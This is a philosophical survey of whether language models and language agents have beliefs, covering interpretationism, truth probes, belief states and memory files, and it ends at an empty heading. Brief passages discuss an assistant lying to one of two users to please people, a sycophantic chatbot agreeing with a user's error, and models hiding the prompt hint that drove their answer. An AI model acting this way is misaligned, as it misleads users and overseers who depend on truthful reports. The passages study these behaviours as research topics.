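*AI Wellbeing* considers agents built on language models and distinguishes two versions of interpretationism. On the pure version, anything we can interpret as having a belief has it. On the supplemented version, it has the belief only if certain background conditions also hold. Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or as an artefact with a function.

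The paper proposes finding out what an agent believes by the method Davidson called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out what a speaker's words mean and what she believes at the same time, assuming that she is mostly right and mostly consistent. The interpreter can use an agent's actions as well as its writing. The paper concludes that these agents have beliefs and desires according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable versions of dispositionalism based only on behaviour. This conclusion does not cover Schwitzgebel's version, which also requires experience.

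The argument depends most heavily on the claim that beliefs explain an agent better than its design does. An engineer who reads "Mill Road bridge closed" in the agent's memory file can predict that it will send the van by the ring road. She bases this prediction on what the note means and assumes that the agent will act sensibly on it. That is very close to crediting the agent with a belief, though at first it looks like an explanation from design. But she could predict a ten-year-old satnav's route from its list of closed roads in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that many of these theories attribute beliefs to simpler systems too.

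### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever avoid theories of belief and start from what anyone can observe. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then give the familiar argument that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, and so has beliefs. They treat the answers as strong evidence of belief, much as a teacher treats a pupil's exam answers, but they do not say that belief consists in answering questions.

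Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate well over 99%. People don't, for example, mistake refrigerators for things with minds. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that produced canned replies by simple rules. They answer that ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a company vice-president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA lost patience after four of its sentences.

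This record comes mostly from a world in which only people could hold a long conversation. Engineers train language models on what people write, so the signs of belief we rely on would appear in the output whether or not the models had beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) adds that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human, and calls such systems "anthropomimetic". Cappelen and Dever compare our evidence to the sight of Jones standing over a corpse with a knife. They say, correctly, that the bare possibility of his innocence should not make us less sure that he did it. But we should be much less sure if we were on a film set, because Jones would be an actor playing a murderer.

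The step from correct answers to knowledge is weaker still. Cappelen and Dever argue that if Claude did not know that Madrid is the capital of Spain, its correct answer would be an unexplained fluke. But its training could explain the answer without knowledge, because the text it learned from repeatedly names Madrid as the capital. A printed timetable also carries information, and as *Are language models rational?* argues, carrying information is not enough for belief. We would need to know what else is required, and a correct answer does not show that.

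### Thermostats, ELIZA and the lookup table

A thermostat switches on the heating when the temperature falls below 18 degrees. We could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism leads us to attribute too many mental states to artificial systems. Critics of interpretationism usually use the thermostat as a counterexample.

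Dennett's condition rules out the thermostat. Anyone who knows that its switch closes at 18 degrees can predict everything it does, including what happens when someone holds an ice cube against it, and talk of beliefs adds nothing. Lederman and Mahowald treat ELIZA in a similar way. Even if it fooled someone for an hour, we would predict its blunders better by thinking of it as a table of stock replies. They accept that rather simple creatures, such as spiders and fish, may still count as having beliefs, which is a problem only for someone who thinks belief requires more than this.

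The philosopher Ned Block's objection is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It talks as well as a person, but it only looks up replies, and its programmers long ago did whatever thinking went into them.

The answer about ELIZA does not work here, because Block's machine makes no blunders for the table to predict and the table is far too large for anyone to use. By Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, beliefs explain the machine's behaviour very well. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about a believer's internal workings, which would mean giving up the idea that only behaviour matters. Schwitzgebel can deny that the machine believes anything, on the ground that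 it has no experiences, but it seems to have belief*. The objection does not defeat Cappelen and Dever's view, because evidence can be good even if it would mislead us in some imaginary case.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be too large. If there were just ten sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of a hundred turns would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has only billions of weights, so it cannot be a table of this kind. The machine is a problem for a definition of belief, but it gives us no reason to think that ChatGPT works by looking up whole conversations.

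### Rival interpretations

The same behaviour can fit different beliefs if we also attribute different desires. When the assistant tells the driver that the bridge is closed, it may believe this and want to help her, or it may believe that she expects to hear it and want to please her. Dennett accepted in *Real Patterns* that two interpretations might sometimes predict behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct.

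When two interpretations fit the same behaviour, we can usually find a case where they predict different things. If an assistant warns a driver that a bridge is closed and she says she is sure it is open, an assistant that wants to help will repeat the warning, and one that wants to please will probably agree with her. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot believes that the bridge is closed or only that this is a good thing to say, because both beliefs may predict the same replies. An agent provides more evidence because it also acts. If it sends a van round by the ring road without telling anybody, a belief about what is good to say does not explain the detour.

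### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour would interpret it as believing that *p*. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. He observes that most philosophers doubt that being interpretable is enough for belief. They can all use "quasi-belief" without settling that question or deciding whether a model has any mental states at all. Block's machine is therefore no objection to Chalmers's account, since he can say that it has quasi-beliefs without saying that it has beliefs.

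He finds the term useful because quasi-beliefs still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful one, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we can expect it to give that solution. Similarly, a programmer who knows whether a model quasi-believes her program is meant for Windows or Linux can predict which commands it will write, even if people disagree about whether machines have beliefs.

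Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the term "quasi-belief" covers too much. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and grants them to a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat. Congdon thinks that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that the label therefore hides the differences between ELIZA and a modern chatbot. The complaint is fair against anyone who stops at the label, but Chalmers did not introduce it to mark those differences, and we can still ask how many quasi-beliefs a system has and how coherent they are. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* similarly recommends treating belief itself as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so that people, language models and simpler systems can all have some of it without being alike.

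Congdon also points out that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to a particular thread of conversation, so he can say that a villain in a fresh conversation is a different quasi-believer. This reply fails if the instruction arrives halfway through a conversation. An actor keeps his beliefs when he plays a villain, and we can check this by talking to him afterwards or by watching how he reacts if a fire breaks out during the play. If nothing in a model's behaviour stayed the same in this way when it played a role, Congdon would be right that we had found little more than a prediction about one context. Chalmers thinks that current models are consistent enough across contexts to have many quasi-beliefs.

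### What behaviour could show

On this view, correct answers to familiar questions are fairly weak evidence of belief, because too many other explanations predict them. The evidence is stronger when attributing a belief lets us correctly predict what a system does in very different circumstances. False statements can provide such evidence. Suppose a model outputs, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Lederman and Mahowald point out that we might then predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If it does, the made-up claim is functioning as a belief would, whatever its origin.

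Schwitzgebel suggests a test that psychologists use with young children. A robot nurse leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while the robot is away. At pill time the robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anybody has moved the pills and starts to search. We can explain this behaviour by supposing that the robot thought the pills were still in the drawer, but it would be hard to explain by where the pills actually were.

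If the model's answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another, Lederman and Mahowald would say that it had no beliefs about Lu, and if its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, they would say that it had no beliefs at all. There would also be little reason to attribute beliefs to a model if someone could predict its answers, right and wrong, from the wording of the questions alone, as easily as we do by attributing beliefs to it.

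A test of this kind cannot show whether the robot feels surprised when it opens the empty drawer, because the robot could stop, ask its question and begin to search without feeling anything. Its behaviour could therefore be enough for belief*, but could not show that it has the experiences Schwitzgebel requires for belief.

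## The view that belief is an internal state that tracks truth

A representationalist would not credit Block's conversation machine with beliefs, even though it talks as well as a person, because it contains only a table of stored conversations, and nothing in it keeps track of whether the Mill Road bridge is closed. A representationalist can look inside a language model too, and more closely than anyone can look inside a brain, because researchers can read every activation, change one, and run the model again from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access makes up for the weakness of the usual ways of measuring belief. For example, we can learn whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a language model cannot receive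 the dollar, and we don't know that it would want one.

### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein first ask whether anything inside a language model represents the world. They argue that language models meet all five of their conditions for representation.

A state that represents something should carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The main example is the Othello model built by Li and colleagues (2023), which had processed only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or picture of the board. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

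This leaves open whether the model uses the information. Its activations might record only the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules of Othello in its own training could compute the board from them. The second condition is therefore causal efficacy, meaning that the state must help produce the system's behaviour. Li and colleagues edited the activations so that, according to the probe, a square changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, which would be hard to explain if only the probe had computed where the pieces were.

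Fodor also required the effects to resemble ordinary reasoning. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 stories about a home-made object and asked whether it was a mop. As with people, its answers depended more on the object's shape and how someone used it than on what its maker had intended. Other researchers have looked beyond answers and traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it, and that the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question. Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures of reasoning. Some models that have learned that A is B cannot answer questions that require knowing that B is A.

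On structural theories, a representation should also mirror what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, which had only processed text, examples that matched names for reds with their numerical colour codes. It could then match names and codes for blues. It seems to have learned from text how colours relate to one another, so that a few examples were enough to connect the whole scheme to the codes.

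The fifth condition is selection. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Some philosophers say its function is to represent such things, because toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Cappelen and Dever, compare training to natural selection. But training to predict text might have selected a state for tracking what people say about bridges rather than whether the bridges are closed. The Othello model avoids this difficulty only because, in its game, what people write never differs from what is true.

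Even if a model meets all five conditions, it may not believe anything, just as a novelist can represent a bridge as closed without believing that it is. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a believer may also need to tag sentences internally as true or false and use the tags to work out what to say. They add that nearly every theory connects belief with action, so the state has to guide behaviour with some stability. They suggest that an assistant that gives the driver and her husband different answers might have one stable aim, such as pleasing people, and be lying to one of them. If researchers could find the tag, they could check whether it stayed the same in both conversations, which would suggest that the assistant had misled one of them, or changed with the wording, which would suggest that it had no settled belief.

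### How a probe works

To look for such a tag, a researcher begins with statements that she knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Toronto is in Japan". She runs each one through the model and copies the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, where the model can have drawn in information from the whole sentence. The copy is a list of thousands of numbers, *h*, and the probe turns it into a probability that the statement is true:

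p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation in *h*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant *b*. The sigmoid function converts the total to a value *p* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for most of the true statements and close to 0 for most of the false ones.

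Suppose there were only two activations, and training arrived at w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 1) would score 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of about 0.88. A statement with activations (−1, 1) would score −3, which gives a probability of about 0.05. If we plot the activations as points, *w* is an arrow, and the probe measures how far along the arrow each point lies, which is why researchers talk of a "truth direction".

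The researcher then stops adjusting the probe and tests it on a new topic. A probe trained on cities that works only on cities may have picked up which cities and countries people mention together. She should also train a second probe on random labels. If that one does well too, this kind of probe is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels, and the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

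*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used this control on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers trained probes to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe, which can combine activations from many places in the text, was right 87.98% of the time. The same kind of probe with random labels was right 28.24% of the time, about the same as guessing. A simple linear probe reached only 31.85%, so the failure of one probe doesn't show that the information is missing. These probes predict the answer the model will give, which may not be the one it takes to be true.

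### Contrast-consistent search

A researcher can label only the statements whose truth she already knows, but she would most like to read a model's beliefs about the others. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

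L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency. A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, so the term is 0 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.64 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.9. A probe could also bring this term to 0 by outputting 0.5 every time. The second term discourages this. It is the square of the smaller output, which is 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5 and only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

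Neither term depends on which statements are true. The loss is zero for a probe that perfectly detects any property that exactly one member of each pair has, and for one that labels every true statement false and every false statement true. The table gives the outputs of three hypothetical probes.

| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for familiar pairings | Probe for the absence of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
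| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toronto is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toronto is not in Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only the sentences without "not" could not tell the first two probes apart. Contrast-consistent search would reject the probe for familiar pairings, which has a loss of 2 on the Paris pair and 1 on the Toronto pair, but it would give a perfect score to the probe that detects "not". Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by centring the activations for each half of the pairs separately, which removes the average difference between the halves. Centring does not remove other properties that divide the pairs, such as being true in a particular novel.

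### How the early probes failed

Both problems turned up in practice. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) retested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained with labels in 2023. The original statements contained no negations. The probes had been right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but with negations added, this fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, where guessing would get 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes that Burns and colleagues had found were also unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased the statements.

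These results concern particular probes from 2022 and 2023. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a later finding that could explain the drop. Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two truth directions, a general one, t₁, and another, t₂, that reverses when the sentence is negated. In a simplified form, the part of the activations that concerns truth is

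h = τt₁ + τqt₂

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that trains only on affirmative sentences may settle on the sum of the two directions, t₁ + t₂, which separates those sentences very well. With negated sentences the activations become τ(t₁ − t₂). If the two directions are equally long and at right angles, the contributions then cancel out, and the probe can only guess. On this account the model was tracking truth all along and the probe was looking in the wrong direction.

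Model size seems to matter too. *How well do truth probes generalise* discusses experiments on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in which probes carried over better to new kinds of statement in the larger models.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on the early failures and on theories of rational belief to set four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

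Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the state be mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. A state fails this requirement if the probe reads "true" for half of the true statements about capital cities and half of the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because a model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since someone who controlled the training text could fill a model with well-supported falsehoods, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. Accuracy is not enough by itself, because the test statements have to be uncontroversial, so nearly all the true ones will also be widely believed and easy to check online, and a probe for either of those properties would score just as well.

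Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with each other. A state fails this requirement if the probe gives 0.9 to "Seven is larger than two" and 0.3 to "Two is smaller than seven". The same probe should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add to 1.

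Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works for cities, arithmetic and everything else. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that truth had different directions for positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model that stored its beliefs differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not read them on a subject where we had no answers to train with. I see no reason for a follower of Fodor to insist on uniformity, since his theory requires an inner sentence to play a certain role but leaves its form open.

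The last standard is that the model uses the state. Suppose it is raining, and a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the state as a belief. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports a state that failed this kind of test, though it represented dependencies between tool calls rather than truth. A probe could read from an agent's activations which of its tool calls depended on which others. When the researchers altered those activations, the probe's later readings changed, but the agent still made the same call. A truth tag that behaved like this would not explain the model's behaviour.

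### Newer probes

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer updates, and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Steering, which means shifting the activations along the direction found by a probe, reliably changed the models' behaviour, and they count this as use. Training on varied data produced truth directions consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The most encouraging results came from single attention heads. They conclude that the evidence fits some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism,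 which holds that a state counts as a belief because of its function in the system.

This is far better than the early probes managed, and it rules out the easy argument that nobody has found anything in a language model that behaves like a belief. But the steering result doesn't show that the model normally uses the added direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) distinguishes whether adding a direction changes a model's behaviour from whether the model depends on that direction, which can only be tested by removing it. It cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention can act through a pathway that is dormant in the unaltered model.

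Moderate coherence is harder to judge, because people are not perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, in tests with statements that were true, false or neither. It proposes measuring how far a model departs from the rules of probability. It also warns that a probe's probabilities are estimates of a model's credences, not direct observations of them. Recalibrating a probe may change a reading from 0.8 to 0.7 without any change in the model.

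A probe can even find a truth-like property in a model that did not write the text. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) run text through an observer model and probe the observer to detect statements that the context does not support. The method works whichever model wrote the text, which makes it useful for catching errors, but it provides no evidence about whether the writing model believed what it wrote.

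### Belief states in the theory of prediction

Some of the most precise results about "beliefs" in language models use the word in a technical sense. A machine with two hidden states, A and B, illustrates it. The machine, a hidden Markov model, prints one letter at a time. In state A it prints F 90% of the time and Q 10%. In state B it prints F 20% of the time and Q 80%. After each letter it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the letters cannot know which state the machine is in, but she can work out how probable each state is. Researchers call this probability distribution her belief state.

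She updates it after each letter *x* by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old distribution and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The bottom line, in which **1** is a column of ones, adds up the results so that the new probabilities sum to 1. If she starts with 0.5 for each state and sees a Q, the top line gives 0.085 for A and 0.365 for B. Dividing both by their total, 0.45, gives about 0.19 and 0.81. She should then expect another Q with a probability of about 0.67.

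Shai and colleagues had found belief states in small networks trained on sequences of this kind. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for them in six openly available language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could read the belief state from the later activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states did very badly.

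In most of the processes, the belief state contains more information than the probabilities of the next letter. The probes recovered this extra information, which suggests that the models represented more than those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the relevant part of the activations. The models predicted about as well as before when the replacement encoded the correct belief state, but much worse when it encoded an unrelated one. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, gave weaker results on some of these tests.

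Goldstein and Levinstein describe the belief states in the earlier experiments as, in effect, credences about the hidden state. This description is fair, since the distribution changes with the evidence and guides prediction. But a belief state is correct if it gives each hidden state the probability that the letters support. In the example, 0.81 for B is correct even if the machine happens to be in A, although a belief that the machine is in B would then be false. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* uses "belief" in the same technical sense. In its experiment, a small Llama model reads a series of whole numbers, and its "belief" is a distribution over their possible sources.

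These experiments also don't test whether a model can combine such a state with anything else. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed can conclude that her bus will be late and that the ambulance needs another route, whereas the machine's being in state B implies only which letters are likely to come next. The results are good evidence that language models can track something hidden and revise their estimate as evidence arrives, but they do not show that models take propositions about the world to be true.

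### Chalmers's propositional interpretability

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. Much work on activations finds concepts instead. For example, researchers have identified thousands of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for particular entities. If they found one for the Mill Road bridge, it might be active whether the model judged that the bridge was closed, wanted to find out, or was writing a story about it, so they might not be able to identify the proposition or the model's attitude to it from that feature alone.

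Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For the delivery agent, it might read: *judges that the bridge is closed; wants to deliver the parcel by noon; judges that the ring road takes twenty minutes*. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he would expect to find occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A log of the activations alone would therefore miss most of a model's beliefs, if it has any.

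Probes are poorly suited to writing such a log because researchers must decide in advance what each one tests for. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a newer method that may work better, in which researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Somebody would still have to check that the answers were true.

### Why internal findings need behaviour

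Friedman and Duede doubt that methods of this kind can distinguish belief from other states with similar functions. Their main example is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a proposition as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the driver has an injured passenger and has heard a rumour that the bridge is closed. She thinks it is probably open, but she takes the ring road because a mistake could be fatal. If she were carrying only shopping, she would try the bridge. What she accepts changes with the stakes, even though her beliefs should depend only on her evidence.

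A state of acceptance might pass for a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, because it could guide a model's output, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent. A probe trained on labelled true and false statements would not distinguish acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find the concepts they started with. For example, probes on the Othello model gave very different results depending on how the researchers classified the game's features.

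Their remedy is to start with behaviour and observe it while varying the model's training and standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools it can use and the contents of its context window. They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We see birds fly first, and then we can ask what feathers contribute to flight.

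The objection succeeds against anyone who would attribute a belief from a probe alone. However, a researcher could give a model the same report about the bridge in several conversations, varying how reliable the report is and how much depends on it, and record both the model's advice and the probe's reading. If higher stakes changed the advice but not the reading, and better evidence changed the reading, the state would look much more like belief than acceptance. The advice alone might not settle this, because "take the ring road" is sensible both for someone who believes the bridge is closed and for someone who is just being careful.

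Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test would itself be a research task. This is a practical difficulty, and they do not claim that internal methods are worthless. The behavioural half of the work has already begun. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether one underlying number can predict a model's various responses about the same unknown. If a probe could read that number from the activations before the model responded, a representationalist would have the kind of state she was looking for and evidence of what it does.

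## The view that an explicit record can supply the beliefs

An engineer can open the delivery agent's memory file and read "Mill Road bridge closed" without using a probe. If the agent consults that sentence whenever it plans a route, perhaps the agent believes that the bridge is closed, even if the language model inside it believes nothing. A system can do something that none of its parts does alone, as a clock tells the time.

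Shanahan left room for this view in the paper where he denied that BOT has beliefs. He considered a system that regularly consults a trustworthy source, such as Wikipedia, and edits its language model to keep the model's predictions accurate. He found it more compelling to credit this whole system with beliefs than to credit either part alone. The model would still only predict sequences of words, and Wikipedia has no beliefs either, since saying that it "knew" where Burundi was is a figure of speech. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* he adds that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats once a system can fetch web pages or run programs. He remains cautious because Alice, when she looks something up, is finding out about a world she shares with other speakers, not just updating a model of word sequences.

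### Language agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine language agents, which combine a language model with files of English sentences about the agent's observations, goals and plans. Older BDI agents similarly keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions. Their main example is a group of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville.

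Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the software adds descriptions of what it observes to a file called the memory stream. The file soon becomes too long to use at once, so the language model rates the importance of each memory and picks out the ones that matter at the moment. It also draws general conclusions from the memories and adds them to the file. Each day it writes a plan from the memories it has selected, and the agent follows the plan until something happens that requires a change. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances.

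The case for beliefs is that the stored sentences function as a person's beliefs do. The agent records what it observes as sentences in the file, the model combines these with sentences about the agent's goals to make a plan, and the agent acts on the plan. A person's beliefs likewise arise from what she observes and combine with her desires to produce action. The argument in *Language Agents* requires only the weaker claim that such agents behave as if they had beliefs, because it aims to show that people could read an agent's plans and stop any that are dangerous.

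*AI Wellbeing*, by the same two philosophers, argues that the beliefs are real. It uses three conditions from Fodor: the states must be capable of being true or false, they must have effects, and our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. A sentence in the memory stream can be true or false, and its presence in the file affects what the agent does. We can also predict the agent much as we predict one another. The paper concludes that these agents have a language of thought, which is English. It infers from their beliefs and desires that things may go well or badly for them, but Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that welfare also requires consciousness.

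*AI Wellbeing* allows that language agents might not have beliefs according to one theory, psychofunctionalism. Psychofunctionalists think we need a scientific theory of the human mind to know what role a state must play to be a belief, and a language agent works so differently from a person that perhaps nothing in it plays that role. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, finds reasons in both the behaviour and the design of language agents to doubt that they have beliefs of the kind relevant to wellbeing.

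The comparison with Fodor is also imperfect, because a sentence in his language of thought has its effects directly, through its form, while a sentence in the memory stream has no effect until a language model reads it. If the model has to understand English for the sentence to play its role, then much of what makes the sentence a belief is in the model, which on this view has no beliefs.

### Otto's notebook

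In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a written record can hold a person's beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down what he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

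Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person could look up as a belief. They count the entries in Otto's notebook because it is always available, he readily consults it when it is relevant, and he trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but they are unsure whether belief requires this.

A database on the delivery agent's own server is at least as available as Otto's notebook. Whether the agent readily consults it depends on the software. A program that checks the list of closures before planning any route meets this condition. An agent like those in Smallville may not, because the model could rate a three-week-old note about the bridge as unimportant and leave it out of the plan. An engineer can also test whether the agent trusts the database. Suppose the database lists the bridge as closed and a driver writes that she crossed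 it this morning. If the agent drops the entry as soon as anyone disagrees, it trusts its database less than Otto trusts his notebook. If it never drops the entry, it meets the trust condition but may fail Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to update on evidence.

Otto, unlike the agent, has a mind before he has a notebook. He understands English, wants to see the exhibition and knows how to walk down a street. The notebook adds a belief to the many he already has. In practice the agent's files do not contain all this background, though a defender of the record can reply that they could. To choose the ring road after reading "Mill Road bridge closed", the agent has to assume that a van cannot cross a closed bridge and that the parcel has to travel in the van. The language model supplies these assumptions, which nobody wrote in the file, so something in the model is already functioning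 as belief.

This is a problem for the claim that the record supplies *all* the beliefs of a system whose model has none. It does not affect the weaker claim that a record can supply some of them, as Otto's notebook supplies the address.

### When the record and the behaviour differ

A programmer can name a file "beliefs" even if the program never opens it. The name would then reflect what the programmer hoped for, not what the agent believes. In most software, labels don't affect what a program does, but a language model reads them with the rest of its input. It may well treat "Mill Road bridge closed" differently under the heading "Your beliefs" than under "Rumours heard in town". The heading can therefore help an entry function as a belief, though only the agent's behaviour can show whether the entry does so.

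Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that an agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored sentences. One critic offered a counterexample based on BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a queue of tasks. Suppose someone alters the queue so that it stores the opposite of every task it receives and reverses the task again when the agent retrieves it. The queue then contains "Do not write a poem", but the agent writes a poem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the architecture still determines what the stored sentence does. Anyone who knows about the two reversals can work out that the agent plans to write the poem.

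The reply is correct, but it changes the view, because we would have to know how the agent uses an entry before we could tell what it believes. If the agent's code reversed each entry in a file of road closures, the entry "Mill Road bridge open" would send the van round by the ring road, and the agent would believe the bridge was closed. An engineer could find the reversal in a few lines of code. When a language model reads the entry, its interpretation depends on billions of weights, and no engineer can look up how they translate it.

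The model may also ignore the entry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. If an agent's model did this, its written plan might cite the stored closures when something else had determined the route. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. The first claim is doubtful, because an agent that records its conversations will put other people's opinions in its own prompts. An engineer can check for the problem by deleting the entry about the bridge and seeing whether the route changes.

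Another objection is that the entries mean something only to the people who designed the system. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a related worry about puppets. We do not think even a lifelike marionette has beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts explain each of its movements. The delivery agent is different, because no engineer is directing it when it sends a van round by the ring road. However, this does not show that the words in the file mean anything to the agent.

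The ink in Otto's notebook also has its meaning only because people use English words as they do. Whether a record supplies beliefs depends on how its owner connects it with the world. Otto uses his entry to get to the museum. If the agent adds an entry when the council closes the bridge, removes it when the bridge reopens and routes its vans accordingly, the entry is connected with the bridge through both its updates and its use. Bender and Koller's octopus had no such connection with the catapult.

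### The belief box experiments

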